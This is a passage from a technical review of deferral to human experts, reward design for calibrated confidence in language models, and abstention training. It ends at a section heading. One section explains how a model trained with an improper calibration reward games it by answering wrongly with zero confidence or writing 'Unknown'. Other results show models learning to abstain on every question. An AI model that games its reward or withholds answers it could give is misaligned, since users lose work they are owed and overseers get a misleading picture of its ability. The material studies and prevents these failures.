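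where both excesses are measured on the whole population and relative to the best achievable value. With one expert, keeping the error rate of the whole system within 0.05 of the best requires an excess loss of at most 0.0003. With three experts, the limit is 0.00008. Training rarely gets that close, and a designer has no way to measure the excess, since the best achievable loss is unknown. The bound confirms that lowering the loss leads in the right direction. It can't replace a test on held-out cases.

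*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) extends these bounds to two-stage training and proves realizable consistency in that setting when each expert has a constant cost. A designer who can't retrain the classifier can therefore still have these guarantees.

None of the three covers a change in the expert. A new radiologist, or the same one at the end of a long shift, has a different h, but the system will keep using the old h until someone collects new answers and retrains the system.

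### Joint training or two separate models?

The simplest alternative to a joint loss is to train a classifier and, separately, a model that predicts whether the expert will be right. After both are calibrated, the system defers whenever the expert's estimated probability of being right is higher than the classifier's. This method is also Bayes-consistent, so with enough data and flexible models it reaches the same decisions as training with a joint loss.

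Joint training has an advantage when the classifier can't be accurate on every type of case. Suppose half the cases are of type A, where the expert is always right, and half are of type B, where the expert does poorly. A small classifier could be right on 80% of both types, or on 55% of type A and 95% of type B. Training it alone would favor the first option, which averages 80% accuracy instead of 75%. But if type A cases go to the expert, the combined system is 90% accurate with the first option and 97.5% accurate with the second.

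Mozannar and Sontag simulated a problem like this 200 times with linear models. Their joint method beat separate models by an average of 6.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 9.1. They got this gain by changing the loss so that the classifier learned only from cases the expert got wrong. The original loss, which has the consistency proof, did no better than separate models.

With deep networks the gains were smaller. On CIFAR-10, with simulated experts who were perfect on some classes and guessed on the rest, training with the joint loss improved accuracy by about one percentage point on average. With only 2,000 training images, accuracy was 70.1% with the joint loss and 62.3% with separate models, which is consistent with one network needing less data than two. On a dataset of offensive tweets, also with a simulated expert, the two approaches were nearly equal, at 92.9%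 and 92.4%.

Mozannar and Sontag's experiment on CIFAR-10 images shows how much the cost of consulting an expert matters. They used crowdworkers' labels as the expert's answers, training on these labels for only 5,000 images and using a model to fill in the answers for the other 50,000.

| | Accuracy of the whole system | Share deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Average annotator alone | 95.2% | 100% |
| Separate models | 95.1% | 21% |
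| Joint loss | 96.3% | 48% |

Per 100 images, the joint system made 1.2 fewer errors than the separate models but sent 28 more images to a person, more than doubling the number of consultations. If a consultation counts as more than about 4% of an error, the separate models as trained are the better system. They matched the annotator's accuracy while consulting the annotator on a fifth of the images.

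Separate models are also easier to maintain. If the expert changes, only the second model needs new data, and temperature scaling still works on the classifier. Verma and Nalisnick know of no general way to recalibrate a model trained with the softmax deferral loss. For a large network with plenty of data, two calibrated models are a sensible starting point. Joint training is worth the extra effort when the classifier is small, labelled data are scarce, or the expert is clearly strong on some inputs that the classifier could leave to the expert.

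Either way, the combined system needs its own evaluation, because it can have faults that neither part has alone. In the tweet experiment, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often harmless tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged than other harmless tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier and 0.03 for an expert designed to be fair. When separate models divided the tweets between the classifier and the expert, the gap was 0.45. The joint loss did not reduce the gap significantly.

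### Breast screening in Germany

Most deferral experiments simulate the expert. The PRAIM study (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) instead followed a system in routine use in German breast screening, where two radiologists read each set of X-rays independently. The study covered 463,094 women and 119 radiologists at 12 screening sites between 2021 and 2023. For 260,739 of the women, at least one of the two readers used software that sorts examinations with a neural network.

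The software acts like a selective classifier with two thresholds. It tags an examination as normal when the network rates it very unlikely to show cancer, and it leaves uncertain ones untagged for the radiologist to judge. If the network rates an examination highly suspicious but the radiologist has called it normal, the software shows an alert prompting a second look.

Radiologists with the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and those without it found 5.7, an increase of 17.6% after adjustment for differences between the groups. Radiologists with the software recalled slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3 without it, so the extra cancers did not come from recalling more people. The software tagged 56.7% of its examinations as normal.

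Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, so the study was not randomised, and the adjustment may not have removed every resulting difference. The detection rates also count only cancers found at screening, so they don't measure how many were missed. Most importantly for deferral, radiologists still read the examinations tagged as normal. The results support using a model's confidence to direct an expert's attention, but they do not directly test what would happen if the 56.7% never reached a radiologist.

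## Training a language model to state how confident it is

A language model generates its stated confidence as text, like the rest of its answer, and ordinary training does little to make that confidence match the model's accuracy. Reinforcement learning can make them match if the reward includes a proper score. During this training, the model writes several responses to each question, and the algorithm makes those with higher rewards more likely.

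### Why a correctness reward leads to overconfidence

Developers usually train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right receives 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" receives 0, so the model learns to answer every question. The reward doesn't depend on any confidence the model states, so it doesn't correct a model that starts out overconfident.

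Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Training it with the correctness reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, raised its accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. When they asked the trained model for its confidence, its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, and its AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, was 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that always stated a confidence of 1 would get the same figures, since it would be wrong 37% of the time and give every answer the same rank.

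The untrained model had a higher ECE, 0.53, but mainly because it made more errors. On six other datasets, training with the correctness reward barely changed accuracy but raised the ECE from 0.40 to 0.46.

### Adding the Brier score to the reward

Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts the Brier score from the correctness reward. With y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c the stated confidence,

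reward = y − (y − c)².

At a confidence of 0.8, a correct answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one loses 0.64. If q is the true probability that the answer is correct, the first term averages q and the Brier score averages q(1 − q) + (c − q)², so the expected reward is

q − q(1 − q) − (c − q)² = q² − (c − q)².

Stating a confidence of q is therefore best, and gives an expected reward of q². Because q² rises with q, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. On the ten-case table, the mean reward is 0.60 − 0.21 = 0.39. Squaring the confidences would raise it to 0.43, and always stating 1 would lower it to 0.20.

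RLCR changes how much the expected reward rises when the model becomes more accurate. Under a correctness reward, raising the chance of being right by 0.05 always adds 0.05. Under RLCR, raising it from 0.05 to 0.10 adds only 0.0075, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.0925. Giving a worse answer never increases the expected reward, but progress on very hard questions adds less to it.

In training, the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. It produces 32 of these responses to each question. Damani and colleagues used 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that many answers would be uncertain.

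The table compares RLCR with other ways of getting a confidence estimate. The unfamiliar tasks are six datasets the model did not train on, covering trivia, math, science and common sense.

| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA (%) | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, unfamiliar (%) | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.7 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
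| Correctness reward, probability of the answer's words | 63.0 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. On unfamiliar tasks its ECE was 0.21, less than half that of the model trained with the correctness reward. That is still too large for a user to treat a stated confidence of 0.80 as an 80% chance that the answer is correct.

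Another test checks whether a model's confidences are consistent with each other, which doesn't require grading any answers. If the model gives different answers to the same question on different attempts, and only one can be right, its confidences in those answers should add up to no more than 1. For models trained with RLCR, the sums clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on unfamiliar tasks.

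RLCR changes the reward and adds a written analysis of uncertainty to the response. Damani and colleagues separated the effects of these two changes by prompting each trained model to respond with and without the analysis.

| Reward in training | Written analysis | Average length (tokens) | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | no | 92 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness | yes | 224 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
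| RLCR | no | 113 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLCR | yes | 249 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Most of the improvement comes from the reward. Writing the analysis adds a little more but doubles the length of the response. The RLCR model in the third row also wrote analyses during training, so the comparison doesn't show how well a model trained without them would do.

On math problems, the analyses were generic and rarely mentioned particular steps, so Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. This raised the AUROC on math from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. They suspect the fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it had learned before.

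### Trained-in and added-on confidence

The separate classifier in the first table is the add-on alternative to RLCR. Damani and colleagues used log loss to train a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, which reads the question and the first model's response and predicts whether the answer is correct. This leaves the first model unchanged but requires running two large models.

On familiar questions, the classifier did about as well as RLCR or better, though it was slightly behind on HotpotQA. On math, both had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifier had an AUROC of 0.78 and plain RLCR had 0.67. The classifier would therefore be the better choice for abstaining on math, because ranking matters most for abstention. RLCR did better on tasks that neither had trained on. After math training, it had an AUROC of 0.60 and an ECE of 0.25 on these tasks, compared with 0.55 and 0.33 for the classifier.

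Lee and Lee (2026) found much the same pattern in *RL-ARC* when they trained two models on math and compared RLCR with another separate estimator.

| Model | Source of confidence | AUROC, math | ECE, math | AUROC, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | separate estimator | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | separate estimator | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
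| Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.22 |

An estimator trained on one kind of question seems to learn what errors look like on those questions, which helps less on other kinds. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR transfers better because the same network solves the problem and evaluates the answer, and because it must keep adjusting its confidence as its accuracy improves during training. They did not test these explanations separately. For the smaller model in the table, neither method ranked answers to unfamiliar questions much better than chance.

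Lee and Lee also found that RLCR can reduce accuracy more than the first experiments suggested. Compared with a correctness reward, it lowered math accuracy by 0.6 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 2.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

Damani and colleagues' main comparison omits an added-on method that needs much less compute, which is to apply Platt scaling to the average probability of the answer's words. On HotpotQA, the unscaled average had a higher AUROC than RLCR (0.72 against 0.69), and its ECE was poor only because almost all the probabilities were too high. Platt scaling on a few hundred labelled questions would keep their order and could remove much of that error. The advantage over RLCR disappears on unfamiliar tasks, where the average's AUROC was 0.60, so the method mainly suits a model that will see one known type of question.

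Lee and Lee ask the model for a second confidence, r, in its reasoning. To the RLCR reward they add a penalty that is a multiple of (c − r)² when the answer is correct and a multiple of r² when it is wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B, this kept nearly all the accuracy of the correctness reward and lowered the ECE on unfamiliar tasks from RLCR's 0.20 to 0.16. They attribute the improvement to the attention to reasoning, but the added terms also make the reward improper. If both multiples were 1, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct would get the highest expected reward at a stated confidence of 0.40. The reward therefore favours understating confidence, which by itself lowers the calibration error of an overconfident model.

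### How a model can game the reward

In reinforcement learning, the model produces both the answer and the stated confidence, so it can earn a perfect Brier score by giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

RLCR's correctness term prevents this only if the Brier term does not have too much weight. Suppose a designer doubles the Brier term to improve calibration. On a question with q = 0.3, an honest attempt then gets an average reward of 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12, which is worse than the reward of exactly 0 for writing nonsense with a confidence of 0. In general, the honest attempt averages q − 2q(1 − q) = q(2q − 1), which is negative whenever q is between 0 and 0.5.

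The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt under four reward functions. Giving up, which means stating a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, earns 0 under all four.

| Chance of being correct q | RLCR | Correctness, doubled Brier | Correctness, log loss | Brier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
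| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | −0.09 |

With the Brier score alone, a model does better by giving up, even on a question it would get right 90% of the time. Doubling the Brier term effectively sets an abstention threshold of 0.5, which the designer may not have intended.

#### Conditions for a safe reward

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe from this. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Assuming both are smooth, the reward is safe exactly when it meets three conditions:

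- As confidence rises, f never falls and g never rises.
- The two slopes balance, so that c·f′(c) = −(1 − c)·g′(c) at every confidence.
- At a confidence of zero, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one, or f(0) ≥ g(0).

The first two conditions make the reward proper, and the third prevents gaming. A model that has probability q of being correct and reports it honestly earns q·f(q) + (1 − q)·g(q) on average. The slope of this average is f(q) − g(q), because the balance condition cancels the other terms. Since f doesn't fall and g doesn't rise, the slope is smallest at q = 0. If f(0) ≥ g(0), a better chance of being correct never lowers the expected reward. Otherwise, a model with a small enough chance of being correct earns more by reducing that chance further.

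RLCR only just meets the third condition, since f(0) and g(0) are both 0. If the Brier term has weight k, f(0) becomes 1 − k, so any weight above 1 can be gamed. Damani and colleagues had already proved the condition for rewards with a fixed bonus for correctness. Log loss fails it at any weight, because a correct answer with a confidence of 0 has an infinite loss. Restricting the range of confidences solves this. For example, log loss with a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, meets the condition if confidences stay between 1/203 and 202/203.

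#### Gaming in practice

Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with these rewards. With the Brier score or log loss alone, accuracy fell below 0.05% on every dataset. When the reward also included a correctness term, accuracy fell only in some cases. The next table gives accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing. The harder questions were missing more of the relevant paragraphs.

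| Reward | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| RLCR | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness, doubled Brier | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness, log loss | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

Doubling the Brier term reduced the number of correct answers by 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. Gamed responses included "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which a reader could easily mistake for well-judged abstention. Average accuracy can also hide the loss, since a model may improve on easy questions while it gives up on hard ones. Tracking accuracy by difficulty and comparing it with that of a model trained on correctness alone would reveal the problem.

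An unsafe reward doesn't always noticeably reduce accuracy. On one set of math problems, the doubled Brier term barely changed accuracy, even on problems the model solved only a third of the time. On a second set, it brought accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty. The model had an incentive to give up in both cases, but training can reinforce that strategy only after the model happens to try it. Stable accuracy on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe, and checking the three conditions first takes almost no effort.

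Safe rewards still differ in how much they penalize overconfidence relative to underconfidence. Under RLCR, overstating or understating confidence by 0.2 reduces the expected reward by 0.04. Tan and colleagues also tried f(c) = c with g(c) = c + ln(1 − c). If q is 0.5, the penalty is then 0.055 for overstating by 0.2 and 0.032 for understating by the same amount. All safe rewards have the same best answer in theory, but the trained models mostly erred in the direction with the smaller penalty. A designer worried about overconfidence can therefore choose a reward that penalizes it more, at some risk to accuracy. On the second set of math problems, the model trained with the logarithmic reward solved only 33% of the easy problems, compared with 51% for the model trained with RLCR.

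### Other ways to train stated confidence

#### Rewards averaged over thresholds, and the critic

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) arrived at the same reward as RLCR in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* by averaging abstention payoffs over equally weighted thresholds, as in the earlier derivation of the Brier score. When they concentrated the weights near 0 and 1, they got a clipped form of log loss instead.

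They also tested taking the confidence from the critic instead of having the model write it. The critic is a second network that PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, trains to predict the reward a response will get. With a correctness reward, the critic minimises a Brier score, so its prediction at the end of a response estimates the probability that the answer is correct.

Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on math and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. The calibration error here is a smoothed form of ECE that doesn't depend on bins.

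| Model and confidence | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 36.1 | 0.786 | 0.560 |
| Equal weights (RLCR's reward) | 39.5 | 0.902 | 0.177 |
| Weights near 0 and 1 | 36.4 | 0.854 | 0.174 |
| Correctness reward, critic | 38.7 | 0.881 | 0.061 |
| GPT-5, stated confidence | 68.0 | 0.706 | 0.160 |

GPT-5, a much larger OpenAI model from 2025, solved far more problems but was worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The critic had the lowest calibration error, but on two sets of somewhat easier problems, neither the critic nor the equal-weight reward was consistently better calibrated.

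On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts that none of the training covered, the critic was instead worse calibrated than the equal-weight reward. Its calibration error was 0.665, compared with 0.459, though it still ranked answers slightly better. Separate classifiers showed a similar pattern, and the critic is in effect a classifier trained alongside the model. Wu and colleagues describe their model's calibration on SimpleQA as comparable to that of some frontier models. But the model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, so an error of 0.459 implies an average confidence of around one half.

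An extension of the method trains the model to state a confidence for each step of a solution, even though the training data include grades only for the final answer. The reward applies to a combination of the step confidences. Multiplying them can hide errors. For example, ten steps at 0.8 each multiply to 0.11, which is a reasonable confidence for a wrong solution, even though the model rates every step as probably right. Using the lowest confidence instead encourages the model to rate the weakest step low. The AUROC for individual steps was 0.79 with this rule, 0.74 with multiplication and 0.62 before training.

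#### Supervised training on the Brier score

Reinforcement learning isn't necessary if the only goal is a better confidence. ConfTuner, a method that Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) present in *ConfTuner*, lets the model answer, checks the answer, and then trains it on the confidence alone. Just before writing a percentage, the model assigns a probability s_i to each whole number i from 0 to 100. The loss is

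Σ s_i (y − i/100)².

If the answer has a chance q of being correct, the expected loss is q(1 − q) + Σ s_i (i/100 − q)². This is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage nearest to q. The sum covers every percentage, so the training signal doesn't depend on which one the model writes. The answer is already fixed when the loss applies, so the model can't lower the loss by choosing a wrong answer.

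Li and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 HotpotQA questions each, with one response per question. This took about four minutes on four GPUs. Average ECE over five datasets, including HotpotQA, fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama, from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral and from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen. Qwen's ECE was still 0.42 on HotpotQA, the dataset it was trained on.

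A Llama model trained this way can also assign confidences to the answers of a model that a designer can't retrain. Its confidences for GPT-4o's answers had an average ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own. Li and colleagues also used the trained confidences for deferral, sending Llama's 100 to 400 least confident answers to GPT-4o for revision. On HotpotQA, this gave up to 9.3% higher accuracy than choosing the same number of answers by the untrained model's confidence.

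#### Log loss, absolute error and AURC as rewards

*Rewarding Doubt*, first posted in 2025, uses clipped log loss as a reinforcement-learning reward, with no separate reward for correctness. Clipping keeps the loss finite, but at the lowest confidence a correct answer still gets a lower reward than a wrong one, so the reward fails the third condition. Damani and colleagues warn that such a reward may lower accuracy. This risk arises only if the reward also trains the answers, so clipped log loss is safe to use when the answers are kept fixed.

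Ma and colleagues (2026) separate the training objective for confidence from the one for reasoning. According to Tan and colleagues, the confidence reward is the negative absolute difference between the stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, and it isn't proper. How much this matters depends on the smoothing. With a single right-or-wrong outcome, the expected reward is highest for stating complete certainty whenever q is above 0.5. If the measure averages many attempts at the same question, it will be close to q, and so will the best confidence to state.

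Luo and colleagues (2026) reward a low AURC, which Tan and colleagues note isn't a proper score either. AURC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a designer who trains on it has to calibrate them before using the formula for t.

#### Several answers, each with a confidence

A single answer with a single confidence can't show that two diagnoses are about equally likely. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, therefore trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write three different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average of the three Brier scores. Each Brier score therefore has a weight of 1/3, well below the limit of 1 above which giving up can earn a higher reward than trying to answer correctly.

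On a medical dataset where several diagnoses could fit the symptoms, three separate responses from a single-answer RLCR model contained 0.65 correct diagnoses on average, while a model that gave several answers in one response averaged 0.77. The second model's first answer was about as well calibrated as the single-answer model's, with an ECE of 0.01 compared with 0.02, but it was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55%.

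On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the first answer was less well calibrated than single-answer RLCR's, with an ECE of 0.31 against 0.13. Puri and colleagues found that the model's three confidences tended to add up to 1, although the correct answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. The reward favoured a lower total, but the tendency persisted after training. A designer could add "none of these" as a fourth option for the remaining probability, though the model would still have to learn how much to assign to it.

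### Does stated confidence track correctness or commitment?

The methods above assume that a stated confidence is an estimate, good or bad, of the chance of being correct. Kumaran (2026) questions this in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Kumaran asked eight models to answer questions and rate their confidence. Each model later saw its own answer and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The models had not been told about this choice when they stated their confidence.

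Stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and confidence format, its AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the choice than for correctness. The probability that a model gave to its chosen option showed almost no such difference. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, this probability also predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 versus 0.51 to 0.68.

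The difference of 0.16 doesn't by itself show that stated confidence is more than a noisy estimate of correctness. Even a noisy estimate will predict abstention very well if the model abstains whenever that estimate is low. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could account for. In the models without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49).

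The remainder is therefore not mostly extra evidence about correctness. This fits Kumaran's explanation that stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to stand by the answer. It also fits the simpler explanation that the remainder is error in an estimate of correctness that affects both stated confidence and abstention. If a model overestimates its accuracy on some topic, the error will raise its stated confidence and make it less likely to abstain, without making its answers any better.

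Kumaran also examined the internal activity of Gemma 4, an open model from Google. A simple classifier that read this activity just after the answer predicted the model's later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Shifting the activity in a direction associated with stated confidence changed how often the model abstained. Stated confidence and abstention therefore share an internal cause, but that would be true under either explanation.

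A model that abstains exactly when its stated confidence is low can still abstain on the wrong questions, so agreement between its confidence and its willingness to answer is not evidence that the confidence is reliable. Checking whether it abstains on the right questions requires graded answers.

Kumaran tested released models without training them on a calibration reward, so the findings apply more to models before RLCR than after it. RLCR rewards confidence only for matching correctness, and the rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 on HotpotQA suggests that it can strengthen the link between the two. Repeating Kumaran's experiment on the same model before and after RLCR would show whether the training also reduces the part of stated confidence that is unrelated to correctness.

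## Training a language model to decide for itself when to abstain

A designer can also train the model to decide when to abstain, without having it state a confidence. The model may write "I don't know" instead of an answer, and the earlier points system becomes the reward (+1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining, −λ for a wrong answer). The best policy is then to answer only when the probability of being correct is above Chow's threshold, t = λ/(1 + λ).

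Describing these payoffs in the prompt, without any training, does little to make models abstain. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models of the time that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for an error and none for abstaining. On math, medical and science questions, the models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and answered more than 10% incorrectly.

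### A penalty as large as the reward

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) set λ to 1 in *TruthRL*, which gives a threshold of 0.5. They trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each question and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Abstentions become more likely when the other responses in the group are all wrong, because they then earn more than the average, and less likely when most of the group is correct.

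The training questions came from CRAG, a set of factual questions. The table shows results on CRAG's test questions for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that could read retrieved documents.

| Training | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Selective risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 47 |
| Abstaining costs as much as an error | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 40 |
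| TruthRL | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 26 |

Compared with the second row, TruthRL had about four points fewer correct answers and half as many errors. On the hardest questions, which almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time. But on grade-school math, which was not in its training, it abstained on only 2.7% of problems and got slightly more problems right than the untrained model.

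Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining, and concluded that 0 was best. But they measured success as correct answers minus wrong ones, which is the same as scoring with λ = 1 and no credit for abstaining. If each abstention earned half a point, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher, at 51.6 against 49.2. A reward of a for abstaining moves the threshold to (1 + a)/2, which is 0.75 for +0.5, and the right value depends on how the model will be used.

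The reward for abstaining can also vary from question to question. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses each group of answers to estimate the probability that the model's accuracy on that question is below 0.5. If a group has five wrong answers and one correct one, this probability is 0.94 and abstaining earns +0.44. If five are correct and one is wrong, abstaining earns −0.44. A correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, in both cases minus half the squared difference between the outcome and the average probability of the response's words.

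Zhang and colleagues tested this on three question-answering datasets with retrieved documents. Accuracy among answered questions averaged 68.7% for a Llama model and 65.2% for a Qwen model, compared with 64.6% and 60.3% under TruthRL. The score at λ = 1, which is correct answers minus wrong ones as a share of all questions, rose from 15.4% to 20.9% for Qwen but stayed at about 21.8% for Llama, which abstained more often.

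### A separate model for each penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each of several values of the penalty λ, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They began with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. The model trained with λ = 0 answered every puzzle and got about 15% wrong. The model trained with λ = 1 abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and errors fell below 2%.

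Training was less predictable at higher penalties. At λ = 10, abstention on the easier puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80, then fell back to 10% by step 300. At λ = 20, the model abstained on everything and never recovered.

When the experiment was repeated on hard competition math with a 4-billion-parameter model, raising λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of all problems, but correct answers also fell, from about 89% to 63%. That is a good trade for a user who loses ten points per error. At that penalty, the model trained with λ = 10 averages 0.35 points per problem, compared with 0.25 for λ = 1 and −0.25 for λ = 0.

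Several models can also form a cascade, in which the most cautious model goes first and each abstention passes the question to a less cautious one. On the puzzles, a cascade of five models got 88.1% right with an average of 2.2 queries, compared with 84% for the λ = 0 model alone. Asking the same model again can also help. With up to 64 attempts per puzzle, the λ = 1 model's abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5% and its correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. The model correctly answered about four-fifths of the puzzles it stopped declining, which suggests it had been too cautious for a threshold of 0.5.

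### Putting the threshold in the prompt

Users need different penalties, and training a separate model for each one takes a lot of compute. Wu and colleagues first tried to train one model for all penalties, and later turned to stated confidence. For each training question, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, told the model to answer only if its confidence exceeded t, and set the penalty for a wrong answer to t/(1 − t).

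On competition math problems, the trained model's rates of abstention and error barely changed with the threshold in the prompt. The model abstained even at t = 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty, and it often scored below a model trained on correctness alone. Wu and colleagues blamed noise from training on many thresholds at once.

Mohamadi and colleagues had a little more success when they put one of five penalties in the prompt. Abstention rose with the penalty, but by only 8 percentage points across the range, against 34 for the separately trained models. A model trained on the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better, so the prompted model had learned little more than a compromise between the penalties. They suggested that the changing penalty acts partly as noise during optimisation.

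### Group normalisation erases the size of the penalty

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more specific cause in GRPO. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each response.

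If six of the eight responses to a question are errors and two are abstentions, the mean reward is −0.75λ and the standard deviation is 0.433λ. Dividing each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation therefore cancels λ.

| Penalty λ | Abstention, mean subtracted | Error, mean subtracted | Abstention, normalised | Error, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
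| 9 | 6.75 | −2.25 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 99 | 74.25 | −24.75 | 1.73 | −0.58 |

The same cancellation occurs in any group with exactly two reward values. If a share ρ of the responses gets the higher reward, those responses have an advantage of √((1 − ρ)/ρ) and the others have −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)), whatever the two rewards are. If all the responses get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing.

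λ affects the advantages only in groups that contain correct answers, errors and abstentions. With three correct answers, three errors and two abstentions, for example, the advantage of abstaining is 0 at λ = 1, 0.50 at λ = 4 and 0.76 at λ = 99. When He and colleagues repeated Wu and colleagues' method, they found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Doubling the group size to 16 didn't fix the problem.

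Normalisation can also change which questions the model learns to answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analysed a model that has almost stopped answering, so that a group of G responses contains at most one answer. That answer's advantage is √(G − 1) if it is correct and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong. If q is the chance of being correct, the average is

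(2q − 1)√(G − 1),

which is positive whenever q is above 0.5. Training then behaves as if λ were 1. A designer who sets λ = 4.5 wants a threshold of 0.82, but training encourages the model to start answering questions with a q of 0.6. Once the model answers those questions more often, the intended penalty begins to count again and pushes the other way. Its answer rate on them therefore settles at roughly 1/G, a number that has nothing to do with the cost of an error.

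TruthRL uses the same normalisation, but its λ is already 1, so this particular distortion leaves its threshold where it should be.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also distort stated confidence. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that GRPO makes models overconfident about chance outcomes and that removing the division reduces this. For example, suppose every response in a group forecasts the same event, which has an 80% chance, and the forecasts are all close to 0.8. Under the Brier score, raising a forecast by 0.01 gains 0.004 if the event happens and loses 0.016 if it doesn't. These balance on average, since 0.8 × 0.004 equals 0.2 × 0.016. But dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss the same size. The gain occurs four times as often, so training pushes the forecasts towards 1.

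### How a model can stop answering altogether
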